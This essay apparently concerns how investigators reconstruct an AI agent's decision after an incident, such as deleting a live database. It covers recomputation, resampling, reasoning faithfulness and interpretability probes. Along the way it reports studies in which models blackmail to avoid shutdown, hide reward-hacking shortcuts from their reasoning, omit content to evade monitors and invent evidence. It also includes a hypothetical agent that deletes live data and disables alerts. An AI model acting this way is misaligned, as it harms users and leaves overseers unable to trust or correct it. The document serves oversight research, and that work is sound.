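Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* measured the effect in September 2025. Researchers gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. The 1,000 answers came in 80 different versions, all identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City", and the answers diverged further from there. When the researchers rewrote the model's basic calculations to add numbers in the same order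 whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

Both versions of Feynman's birthplace are true, but rounding can also change whether an answer is right. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a server and got different answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems. If "delete" and "ask" have almost equal scores, which one the agent writes could depend on how many other customers are online.

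Recomputing the internal state from fixed tokens prevents the text from diverging, but rounding differences remain because processing a whole text at once groups the sums differently from generating it token by token. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) generated text with the model Llama 3.1 8B and fed it back. With vLLM, a widely used program for running models, the token scores matched to the last bit at only 53 of 384 positions. All 384 matched in vLLM's mode for consistent results. On another model, Gemma 3 4B, the same mode produced matches at only 5 positions in one configuration and 192 in another. With the researchers' own software, the scores matched at every position on seven models.

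For most reviews, a mismatch in the last bits will hardly matter. Cankaya found that even a major update to the software library shifted a model's internal state by only 1–5%. If a reviewer concludes that the agent believed the database was live, and a shift of that size overturns the conclusion, the evidence was too weak to rely on. Reviewers can guard against this by recomputing the state under several settings and checking whether the conclusion changes.

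Many large models need more care because they are *mixtures of experts*. Their layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. When two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can send the token to the other one, which changes the calculation. Ma, Zhang and colleagues had such a model solve 2,048 mathematics problems and then processed the same text with different software (*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, 2025). About 10% of the routers' choices changed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer.

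*Router Drift Control* (2026) shows mathematically that two different routes through a model's experts can produce identical token probabilities. A recomputation that reproduces the output perfectly may therefore have used different experts from the original run, and a reviewer may not notice this from the output.

The answer is to record the routes as well. When Ma and colleagues saved each choice of expert and made the second pass use the same experts, the gap between the two sets of probabilities halved, to nearly the gap found in a model without experts. Training software already does this routinely. *Miles v0.1* (2026), for example, describes a system that records the chosen experts alongside the tokens throughout multi-step tasks. If a model has 60 layers and picks eight experts in each, with one byte per choice, the record takes 480 bytes per token, or 48 MB for 100,000 tokens. That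 is far more than the text takes but a tiny fraction of 131 GB.

### The price of an exact match

Consistent arithmetic used to be slow. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test, a batch of work took 26 seconds normally, 55 with consistent arithmetic, and 42 after some improvement. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request for consistent results could cut the speed of every request in its batch by 56%, and suggests that this may be why developers had mostly limited such results to debugging and verification.

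The slowdown from making calculations consistent shrank quickly during 2026. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) kept the fast calculations but fixed the batch size, filling empty places with dummy entries, which made the system 15–324% faster than the usual consistent methods. Xin and colleagues found that many fast calculations are already consistent, and that inconsistency arises when the software switches between them as the load changes. By preventing the switching, they got consistent results at 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the standard consistent modes. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese model, describes consistent calculations throughout the system with minimal loss of speed.

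Cankaya avoids almost all of the overhead by recording what the calculations depended on instead of changing them. The record includes the type of chip, the exact weights, how the developer divided the model among chips, the software versions and the batch size at each step. Only the batch size changes while the model is running, and recording it adds one number per step. The method failed only for a few models in a compressed format whose calculations add numbers in a truly unpredictable order.

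For incident reviews, keeping this record looks better than running the model in a slower, consistent mode. Nobody knows in advance which task will end in an incident, so a developer relying on the slower mode would have to use it for everything. Both the record and the consistent modes are useful only to someone who can match the original conditions. Zhao and colleagues guarantee identical results only with the same weights, hardware and software, and the same division among chips. If the original hardware is no longer available, Cankaya's program can partly replace it by imitating the rounding of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor. The program reproduced the internal numbers of a small model exactly, but it does not yet handle mixtures of experts.

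### What else the model would have done

Recomputation recovers what happened inside the model on one occasion. To find out what else the model might have done, a reviewer has to resample, which means running the model again from a recorded point and letting it generate new tokens. The reviewer can leave the context unchanged to see how often the model repeats the decision, or edit the context to see what affects the decision.

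One rerun gives very little evidence of how often an agent would act the same way. If an agent deletes the database in 30 of 100 reruns, its true rate is probably between 21% and 39%. If it never does so in 100 reruns, the rate could still be 3%, because an agent with that rate would complete 100 reruns without a deletion about one time in 20. Reruns also need a safe copy of the environment. If the agent writes a command that was not in the original run, someone has to simulate the reply, because the log doesn't contain one.

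Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used resampling to find out which steps in a model's reasoning matter in *Thought Branches*. They gave four open models a fictional scenario in which a model can blackmail an employee to avoid being shut down, and collected 20 examples of blackmail from each model. Then they reran the model 100 times from each sentence of its reasoning. When they deleted a sentence, the model often made the same point again later, so they kept resampling until the point no longer appeared. Sentences about self-preservation were easy to remove, and doing so barely changed what the models did. Sentences that laid out a plan had more effect.

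In the same experiments, the researchers inserted their own sentences of doubt or ethical concern into the reasoning, and the models' behavior mostly stayed the same. Sentences with the same meaning that the models generated during resampling had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. An investigator who writes "this database may be live" into an agent's reasoning and sees no change should therefore not conclude that the thought would have made no difference. The sentence may have had no effect because it didn't fit the surrounding text.

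Reruns show what the model tends to do, but a reviewer may want to know about one decision. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, explain why the two can differ. A rerun with fresh random draws is a new event, so to learn what would have happened on the original occasion in a different context, the reviewer has to change the context and keep the original draws.

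Most software picks a token by adding a random number to each token's score, scaled by the temperature, and choosing the highest total. Suppose the agent that scored "delete" at 2 and "ask" at 0, at a temperature of 1, drew random numbers of −0.5 for "delete" and 1 for "ask". The totals were 1.5 and 1, so it deleted. If a clearer warning would have lowered the score for "delete" to 1, the same random numbers would have given totals of 0.5 and 1, and the agent would have asked. Fresh reruns with the clearer warning would still delete about 73% of the time, which suggests that the warning would probably not have saved the database, but on this occasion it would have.

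A warning can affect an agent's decisions even if the agent deletes at the same rate with and without it. If the agent deletes in half of its reruns either way, the warning may have done nothing, or it may have reversed every decision, causing deletion in half of the cases and preventing it in the other half. Ravfogel and colleagues show that reruns alone cannot, in general, distinguish these possibilities.

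A developer that saved the random seed can repeat the original draws. Without the seed, investigators can only infer random numbers that fit the recorded text. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that this inference always raises the estimated probability of the token the model actually chose. The method is therefore biased towards finding that nothing would have changed. Even with the seed, the comparison becomes less meaningful after the first changed word, because the old random numbers now apply to a different sentence.

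I think the two methods suit different parts of a case.

 

Fault depends on how the agent usually acts on the same evidence, because the luck of a single random draw doesn't show how well it used its information. An agent that deletes 88 times in 100 is no more careful the 12 times it asks. Causation, however, depends on the particular occasion, so if the database's owner claims that a missing warning caused the loss, the original random draws are the relevant ones.

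### What puts reconstruction out of reach

Some information is lost before anyone knows there will be a review. Several providers show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, so even a customer with perfect logs can't supply the text needed to recompute the model's internal state. Many agents also keep notes between tasks and revise them as they go. Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that when software overwrites these notes, the old version can't be restored. Jarmak recommends keeping an unaltered record and deriving the working notes from it.

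Websites also change, which affects resampling because a rerun may open a link that the original agent ignored, and that page may have since changed or disappeared. Recomputation is unaffected if the log contains the page as the model received it.

Silent updates are harder to detect because the log can look complete. Karvonen and colleagues describe a fault in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks. It stopped the software from choosing the most likely tokens, and the model sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A record of the model's name and weights would not have revealed the fault. A reviewer who reran the case on the repaired software would have tested a better system than the one that made the decision. Customers who suspect that a provider has switched models have to rely on statistical tests such as *API-TAIL* (2026).

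Finally, the weights may be gone. Developers retire old models because keeping each one available costs money. In its November 2025 *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model that it releases publicly or uses significantly internally, for at least as long as the company exists. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* (2025) that this went beyond anything he had seen from other AI labs. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process, according to the company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

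The promise covers less than a reviewer would want. An experimental version that the company tested briefly and never released might not count as in significant internal use, even if it caused harm during the test. The promise also doesn't cover the software and chips needed for an exact recomputation, or give outside investigators any right to use the weights. There may also be good reasons to break it. *On model weight preservation* argues that if a model turned out to be extremely dangerous, keeping its weights could be reckless, because someone might steal them or the model might copy itself elsewhere. The developer would then have to destroy the evidence when an investigation was most needed.

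## Can the model's own account of its reasons be trusted?

Most reviewers will never recover a model's internal state, but they can often read what it wrote about its reasons. The model may have written some of this while deciding what to do, and some only afterwards, when people asked it to explain itself. The reasoning it wrote before acting is much better evidence, but it can still leave out something the model acted on, or include reasons that had little to do with the decision.

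### Reasons offered too late

American courts have a strict rule about government agencies that explain a decision after making it. The rule comes from a dispute over Federal Water Service Corporation, a utility company whose managers needed the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to approve a reorganisation. While the SEC considered their plans, the managers bought preferred shares in the company for about $328,000. Under the final plan, those shares would have become stock with a book value of about $1.16 million. The SEC conceded that the managers had bought honestly and at a fair price, but it refused to let them convert the shares because it believed that courts had long forbidden people in positions of trust to trade this way.

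In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), the Supreme Court found that courts had never imposed such a ban. The SEC's lawyers argued that its long experience of reorganisations justified one anyway. The Court accepted that the SEC might have had the power to act on that ground, but the SEC had not done so, and the Court would judge it by "what the Commission did, not by what it might have done". The SEC then rewrote its reasons and reached the same result, which the Court upheld in *SEC v. Chenery Corp* (1947).

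The Court applied the rule again in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of University of California* (2020), after the department tried to end DACA, a programme that protected people from deportation if they had been brought to the country illegally as children. Nine months after the department decided to end the programme, a new secretary wrote a memo defending that decision. The Court dismissed most of her reasoning as "post hoc rationalization". The department could explain its original reasons more fully or make a new decision for new reasons, but it could not defend the old decision with new reasons.

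Reviewers of an AI incident need to be just as careful about timing. Suppose an agent deletes the live database orders_copy, and a week later its developer announces that the model believed it was deleting a test copy. Like the SEC's lawyers, the developer is offering a reason after the fact. The reason may be good, but someone has to show that the model had it when it deleted the database.

Asking the model for its reasons does not settle what they were, because its answer is also a reason given after the decision. Investigators still ask, as they did with Claude Mythos 5, and the answer may suggest something to look for in the log. Rerunning the model produces a new decision, like the SEC's second order, so the reasons it writes then are not a record of its original reasons.

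The rule does not apply to every public body. An appeals court will uphold a correct ruling even if the lower court gave the wrong reason, and *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* points out that the Supreme Court regularly upholds laws on grounds Congress never stated. Agencies are different because Congress has entrusted certain judgments to them, and a court that supplied a better reason would be making the agency's decision for it. By the same logic, nobody needs to know an agent's reasons for adding up a column of figures correctly, but its reasons matter more when someone has left it to judge whether a database is safe to delete.

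But *Chenery* is a test of whether an order is valid, while incident reviewers judge whether an action was reasonable and what the agent knew. If the evidence in the context left no serious doubt that orders_copy was a test copy, deleting it was reasonable, even if the agent wrote down a poor reason. Written reasoning is only evidence for the reviewer, and it can be false even when the model wrote it at the time of the action.

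### A false reason given on time

Officials can also give false reasons at the time they decide. In 2018 Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census, saying the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. He gave this reason when he acted, so *Chenery* alone would not have ruled it out. But more than 12,000 pages of internal documents showed that Ross had started work on the question about a week after taking office, and that his staff had then looked for another department to request it. His policy director saw his task as to "find the best rationale". In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court concluded that the stated reason "seems to have been contrived" and sent the decision back.

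The Court also held that judges may not reject a stated reason merely because the official had others as well. It is useful to distinguish incomplete reasons from false ones in models too. If an agent writes that it deleted a database to free up space, its account is incomplete if the user's impatience also influenced it, and false if space had nothing to do with it. Eidelson, writing in the Yale Law Journal, adds that the Court disfavours explanations that shift responsibility elsewhere. An agent would be doing this if it wrote that the user had required the deletion when the user had only asked it to tidy up.

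Justice Thomas warned in dissent that accusations of false motives are easy to make. They are hard to prove against a model, which has no policy director or internal emails to provide evidence. But researchers can put a model back in the same position, change one detail and see whether it still gives the same reasons, which no court can do with an official.

### Planting a cue

The usual test of faithfulness, the degree to which stated reasoning reflects what produced the decision, starts with a planted cue. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a note that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful account would mention it. The result is a rate:

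acknowledgement rate = switches where the model mentions the hint / all switches to the hinted answer

How often models acknowledge the cues that influenced them depends heavily on which text the researchers read. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports that the twelve reasoning models tested in *Lie to Me* acknowledged these cues 87.5% of the time in their thinking, but only 28.6% of the time in the output they presented to the user.

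How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which the model DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. It acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A reviewer needs the rate for the kind of influence suspected in the case, so an average of the two would not help.

These rates determine how much a reviewer can infer when the model doesn't mention a cue. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a cue influenced a decision, and the model never mentions a cue that had no influence. If the model acknowledges 87.5% of the cues that influence its decisions, finding no mention lowers the chance to about 11%. If it acknowledges 28.6% of them, the chance falls only to about 42%, and if it acknowledges 2%, the chance barely falls, to about 49.5%.

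Planted-cue tests count only the cases in which the hint changed the answer, but an incident reviewer often wants to know about a warning that didn't change the decision. For example, the agent may have noticed that orders_copy had grown overnight and deleted it anyway. The tests don't measure how often models write down a warning and then disregard it, so the published rates are at best a rough guide for incident reviews.

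Models also reason unfaithfully when nobody has planted anything. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used naturally worded questions and found models with systematic biases that they never mentioned in their written reasoning. Some also used plainly illogical steps to get through a problem. Models trained to think before answering generally did better, but they still had these faults.

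Other researchers cut the reasoning short, paraphrase it or insert a mistake, then check whether the answer changes. If a model gives the same answer without the second half of its reasoning, that half probably made no difference. The earlier work that *Lie to Me* reviews suggests that faithfulness depends on the task and on how the reasoning is structured, as well as on the model. A developer therefore cannot measure it once, on quiz questions, and assume that the result holds for an agent managing a server.

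### Opposite answers from similar reasoning

Agents often have to choose between what they learned in training and what is in their context. For example, an agent may have learned that "_copy" means a test database, but then read a file suggesting that this one is live. Jeripity Venkata studied this kind of conflict with 200 factual questions, half about famous subjects and half about obscure ones. Eight model configurations, some differing only in whether thinking was switched on, answered each question after seeing a document that gave a wrong answer.

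On the obscure questions, the experiment presented the document in two ways. In one, the model answered first, and the user then said they had found a source that disagreed. In the other, the model was instructed to use its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. In 71 cases, a model followed the document in one version and rejected it in the other.

Jeripity Venkata then measured how similar the reasoning was, on a scale where 1 means the same. Reasoning that led to opposite answers scored 0.784 on average, compared with 0.817 for reasoning that led to the same answer and 0.140 for unrelated questions. For example, the document described Tsutomu Seki, a Japanese astronomer, as a politician. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted this once and rejected it once, but both times it wrote that Seki was an astronomer, had discovered the comet Ikeya-Seki and taught the guitar.

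This result looks worse for the models than it is. Before comparing the texts, Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge", where a model would be most likely to state what it was relying on. The facts about Seki are also the same whichever answer the model gives. The result supports the narrower conclusion that most of what these models wrote displayed knowledge rather than explaining their choice. A reviewer who finds an agent's reasoning detailed and sensible has therefore learned little about why it acted.

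The models also rated their confidence from 1 to 5 before answering. On obscure questions, they followed the false document more often when their rating was low, and their ratings were slightly higher when they already knew the right answer. Jeripity Venkata recommends that people who monitor models pay attention to confidence instead of arguments. But prior knowledge explained only about 2% of the variation in the ratings, which is far too little to support a finding about a single decision. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also followed the document with high confidence in many cases, even when the instructions had warned about errors.

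Sometimes a model invented its evidence. When the false document placed The Hague in Douglas County, Llama 4 Maverick wrote that it had found a village of that name in Nebraska, but no such village exists. An automatic check flagged false claims of independent knowledge in 15.2% of the answers in which Llama followed the document. After correcting for the check's errors, the figure is about 9%. An agent could similarly write that it had "confirmed" a database was unused, and a reviewer would need the log of its tool calls to tell whether it had run a query.

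When the eight models reached a clear conclusion in their written reasoning, they nearly always acted on it. In 2,263 answers that followed the document, Jeripity Venkata confirmed only one in which the model had reasoned that the document was wrong. But all eight are now well behind the strongest models, and answering trivia is much simpler than running a long task.

### Google's accidental experiment

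Training can also teach a model to leave things out of its reasoning. Developers try to discourage *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a good score through a shortcut, such as editing a test so that faulty code passes. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) described a small training run in which a penalty for such shortcuts could accidentally also apply to the model's written reasoning. Google did not use this run in any model it released.

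*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes results from a training run in which words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the model's solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a similar run where the scoring process no longer had access to the model's reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start.

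If those features fairly measure the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end of training for every 100 at the start. The number that the model mentioned fell from about 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. Someone reading only the model's reasoning would have concluded that the training was working.

This was one small run with one comparison, but the comparison makes it likely that the penalty caused the silence. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives it as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The German officers who inflated reprisal figures in their war diaries were also writing for superiors who would judge them by what they wrote. A reviewer should therefore ask the developer whether training rewarded or penalised the reasoning, since the incident log cannot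 show this.

### Reasoning that shows less

Models may also need to write less as they improve. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, uses the term *monitorability* for how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties that support monitorability are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

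*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes two of these changes. Recent models can solve much harder mathematics problems than earlier ones without writing out any working. They are also better at leaving specific things out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, although they struggle to keep this up when the reasoning runs to tens of thousands of words. AISI explicitly told the models to omit things, so its tests show what models can leave out, but not how often they do so in ordinary use.

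A developer may not know that a model can control its reasoning. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro does this better than any newer model, but that nobody realised it at first because the test did not exist when the model came out. An investigator who relied on that model's reasoning at the time would have had no reason to doubt it. If the weights still exist, investigators can run newer tests on an old model and revise how much they trust what it wrote.

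### Raw reasoning and summaries

Many reviewers get only the summaries of the model's reasoning that providers show to customers. Providers withhold the raw text partly because competitors could use it to train their own models. The problem is similar to the one in *Chenery*, because the summary is produced after the reasoning is finished, by something other than the process that made the decision.

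Suppose an agent wrote, "This has grown since yesterday, so someone may be using it, but the name says copy and the user is in a hurry." A summary might read, "Concluded that the database was a copy and could be deleted." The summary describes the decision correctly but omits the only evidence that the agent knew the database might be in use. A reviewer who saw only the summary might call the deletion careless when the agent had knowingly taken a risk.

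The figures from *Lie to Me* suggest how much of a model's thinking can be missing from what users see, although they compare thinking with final output, not with summaries. Jeripity Venkata found a smaller gap of the same kind. When a model gave opposite answers, the thinking behind them was less similar (a score of 0.709) than the visible reasoning (0.787). This result came mostly from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and seven pairs from Claude showed no gap. The thinking came through the companies' public interfaces, so some of it may already have been summarised.

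A company investigating its own agent may therefore be able to establish less than the provider could. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI which nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that developers should not make models more capable if that makes them harder to scrutinise. A practical first step would be a contract that requires the provider to keep the raw reasoning and release it to an investigator after a serious incident. Without the raw text, a reviewer can use a summary to decide what to check, but should not assume that anything missing from the summary was also missing from the model's reasoning.

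### When it shows what the model knew

Investigators still rely on written reasoning more than on any other evidence of what a model had noticed, and with good reason, since the model writes it before anyone knows the outcome and people can read it without special tools. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) notes that developers typically have one model watch another by reading its actions and reasoning, so the same text can help prevent an incident and explain one. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call monitoring a model's reasoning imperfect but promising, recommend using it alongside other safety methods, and warn that it may be fragile.

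Models also cannot do some tasks without written reasoning. A model can do only a limited amount of computation per token, so it must spread a long calculation over many tokens and write down intermediate results for later steps to use. If an agent needed written reasoning to work out from forty scattered log entries that a database was receiving 900 orders a day, the steps it wrote were probably the ones it used. AISI's results suggest that this argument will apply to fewer tasks as models improve. A reviewer can check whether it still applies by giving the same model the same problem and letting it write only the answer.

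The clearest evidence that an agent knew something is a specific mention of it before the act. If the agent wrote in its raw reasoning that orders_copy was growing and might be live, the reviewer can conclude that it had registered the warning, because it is very unlikely to have written that by chance. Such an admission is even more credible if training had discouraged it. But the admission does not explain why the agent went ahead. To learn that, the reviewer would need to resample from that point and see which parts of the reasoning affect the decision.

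A statement in the agent's favour needs more support. "This is clearly a test copy" may be an honest conclusion or a justification for something the agent was going to do anyway, so the reviewer should compare it with what the agent did. For example, an agent that believed it was deleting a test copy would have had little reason to switch off alerts to the owners of the live database.

An account that doesn't mention the warning is the hardest to interpret, because the agent may have registered the warning without writing it down. The omission is stronger evidence that the agent missed the warning if the same model nearly always mentions similar warnings in reruns, including the ones it disregards. Without such a pattern or further evidence from the internal state, the reviewer can conclude that the agent should have known about the growth, but not that it did.

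## Can interpretability show what the model had registered?

If a model's reasoning never mentions a warning, the only remaining evidence that it noticed the warning is in its internal state. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers in that state represent and how they produce the output. Investigators need this work more as models write out less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Current tools can give useful evidence that a model had registered something, but they rarely prove it for a single decision.

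### Registered, and acted on

To show that the agent that deleted orders_copy had registered the database's overnight growth, reviewers need evidence that its internal state represented the growth when it wrote the command. To show that the growth affected the decision, they also need evidence that this representation influenced the command.

A model's state contains a great deal of information that doesn't affect what the model does, so evidence that it represented a fact is not evidence that the fact influenced its decision. For example, the state might encode that the name "orders_copy" has eleven characters, but nobody would conclude that the agent deleted the database because of the length of its name.

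Showing that the representation didn't influence the command doesn't clear the agent either. The agent may have recognised that the database was live and deleted it regardless, or it may have represented that fact only as a by-product of reading the file listing. In both cases, the representation would make no difference to the command. To tell them apart, reviewers can check whether the representation affects anything else, such as the model's answer when someone interrupts it and asks whether the database is in use.

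*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* offers some support for this distinction. It describes a small set of representations that a model can report and reason with, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. When the researchers suppressed this set, the model still wrote fluently but did poorly at complex reasoning. A fact found in this set more plausibly counts as something the model knew than a fact found elsewhere in its state.

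### A probe for the live database

The simplest tool is a *linear probe*, a formula that estimates from the internal state whether some statement is true. To build one for this case, a developer could create 2,000 practice tasks, half with a live database and half with a test copy, and make the evidence obvious in each. The developer runs the model on all of them and saves the list of numbers, h, at one layer just before the model acts. A program then finds the weights w and the constant b that best separate the two groups:

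score = w · h + b

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−score))

The developer tries the probe on new tasks, where it flags 90% of the live databases and wrongly flags 5% of the test copies. Then the developer recomputes the agent's state in the disputed case and applies the probe, which gives a positive reading.

What this implies depends on how often the model registers such a fact in similar cases. If that base rate is r, then

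P(registered | positive) = 0.90r / (0.90r + 0.05(1 − r))

| Base rate | After a positive reading, with the error rates above | If the probe catches 70% and wrongly flags 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 27% | 7% |
| 10% | 67% | 28% |
| 50% | 95% | 78% |

The last column may be more realistic, because the evidence was obvious in the practice tasks but is only one line in a long file listing in the disputed case. The developer therefore needs practice tasks as hard as the real one. Nobody can observe the base rate directly, but reviewers can rerun the model from a point before the decision and count how often it mentions the growth. That gives a rough minimum for the base rate, since the model may register the growth without writing about it.

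Real probes can do better than this one. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) set a probe to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, and it caught 95–99% of a model's deceptive ones. But the ordinary chats had nothing to do with deception, so the probe might wrongly flag far more than 1% of honest answers about a situation where deception is tempting.

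A probe picks up whatever separates the two groups. If the live databases in the practice tasks happened to have longer logs, the probe may be measuring log length. Even a well-made probe shows only that the information could be extracted from the model, and the model may not have used it.

Reviewers can also get a false positive by checking enough places. If they apply a probe with a 5% false-positive rate to 20 tokens, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. In 2009, neuroscientists demonstrated the same problem by showing a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations while it was in an MRI scanner. Because a standard analysis did not correct for the number of spots tested, it found apparent responses to the photographs in the salmon's brain.

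Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probes and several other tools can produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Reviewers should therefore choose the layer and token before they look at the disputed case, and run the same analysis on a random network as a check.

### Putting the state into words

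A probe can answer only the question it was built for. *Natural language autoencoders* instead describe a model's state in ordinary text, so they can bring up something nobody thought to ask about. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them from two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives the numbers h from a single token and writes a description z. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to recover the numbers. Training reduces the average error:

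error = ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here R(z) is the reconstruction. The finished systems recovered 60–80% of the variation in the numbers. The formula does not reward descriptions for being true or readable. They are readable mainly because the researchers first trained both copies on text summaries that another Claude model had written.

The descriptions have still led to discoveries. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Russian appeared in the descriptions well before the model wrote any, and they suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to look for and find training examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not.

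But the descriptions often contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one named a source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details and that claims recurring at several tokens were more often true. However, they could check only claims about the text, because nobody can look up what the model believed.

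*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* tested such claims indirectly by measuring how often the descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 thought it was being tested. The researchers counted a session if the description of any of 50 randomly chosen tokens suggested this. They counted only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions (4%), and both were conversations about designing tests. On a standard set of programming problems, the figure was 26%. This difference is good evidence that the descriptions contain information about the model's suspicions, but the model wasn't necessarily suspicious in exactly 26% of cases.

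The method also misses things. In a test that tempted Opus 4.6 to commit blackmail, the descriptions mentioned that the model might be in a test less often than the model's own writing did. Even at tokens right next to where the model wrote this, the descriptions gave no sign of it. So if the descriptions of the database agent's state never mention the growth, that is only weak evidence that the agent missed it.

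The *template lens* is a simpler tool that measures how closely a state resembles the average state that comes before a given word in a large collection of text. A state that resembles those before "perhaps" may indicate doubt. The tool gives only a score for each word, so reviewers need a comparison to interpret it. When Anthropic applied it to one of the 2026 incidents, words of doubt scored high at 11.6% of positions in the sentences of interest and at 8.2% of positions in matched sentences. About seven in ten of the high scores would therefore have been expected anyway.

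The *Jacobian lens*, introduced in the global workspace paper, lists words that an internal state makes the model more likely to write, now or later. Researchers build it by measuring how small changes in the state affect the model's output across 1,000 texts and averaging the results. In one example, the words showed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had registered a bug in code. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* recommends the lens for generating hypotheses, but expects it to give many false positives and miss important things. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, have since improved it by discarding groups of states that added noise to the average.

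### From the input to the command

These tools describe a state. To find out what produced a command, researchers can start with *feature attribution*, which scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. One method removes a part and measures how the output changes.

Suppose the agent asks before deleting anything if it sees either the overnight growth or the user's message about the billing team. Both are in its context, and it asks. Removing either one changes nothing because the other is still there, so both score 0. Another method, Shapley values, adds the parts in every possible order and averages the effect of each. In each order, whichever warning comes first gets all the credit, so both score 0.5. A reviewer would report that neither warning mattered or that they mattered equally, depending on the method used.

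Attribution also can't show how the model interpreted a warning. Researchers use *circuit tracing* to try to follow the steps between input and output. They usually begin by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to express the model's state as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. They then estimate how strongly each feature affects later features and the final output.

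Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this method on a case much like the database agent's. They gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The trace showed that it had worked out an answer ending in 91 while reading the question. Its reply drew on the tool's result too, but more strongly on its own answer. A reviewer could conclude that the model had probably registered the tool's result and overridden it, which the log alone would not show.

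The typical mistake is to generalise from one narrow task. Attention heads are parts of a model that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes one that seemed to continue sequences, such as the days of the week. On a wider range of text, it also copied words, made comparisons and produced acronyms. A reviewer who labels a component "detects live databases" after studying a hundred database tasks could make the same mistake.

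Researchers introduced the dictionary because individual neurons, the small units inside each layer, seemed to respond to unrelated things. Recent work suggests that the dictionary may often be unnecessary. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in one open model have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says the figure depends on what counts as one job.

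Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the idea on another open model. They wrote short descriptions of what each neuron responds to and gave them to a second model, which could distinguish passages that made a neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. A review would require a harder test, because random text rarely mentions databases, and a reviewer needs to distinguish a model that recognised a live database from one that was only reading about one.

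Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons contribute to the output and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But the same neuron can contribute to unrelated facts in different cases. One neuron helped a model produce "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. A reviewer who saw only that this neuron had fired could not tell which John was involved.

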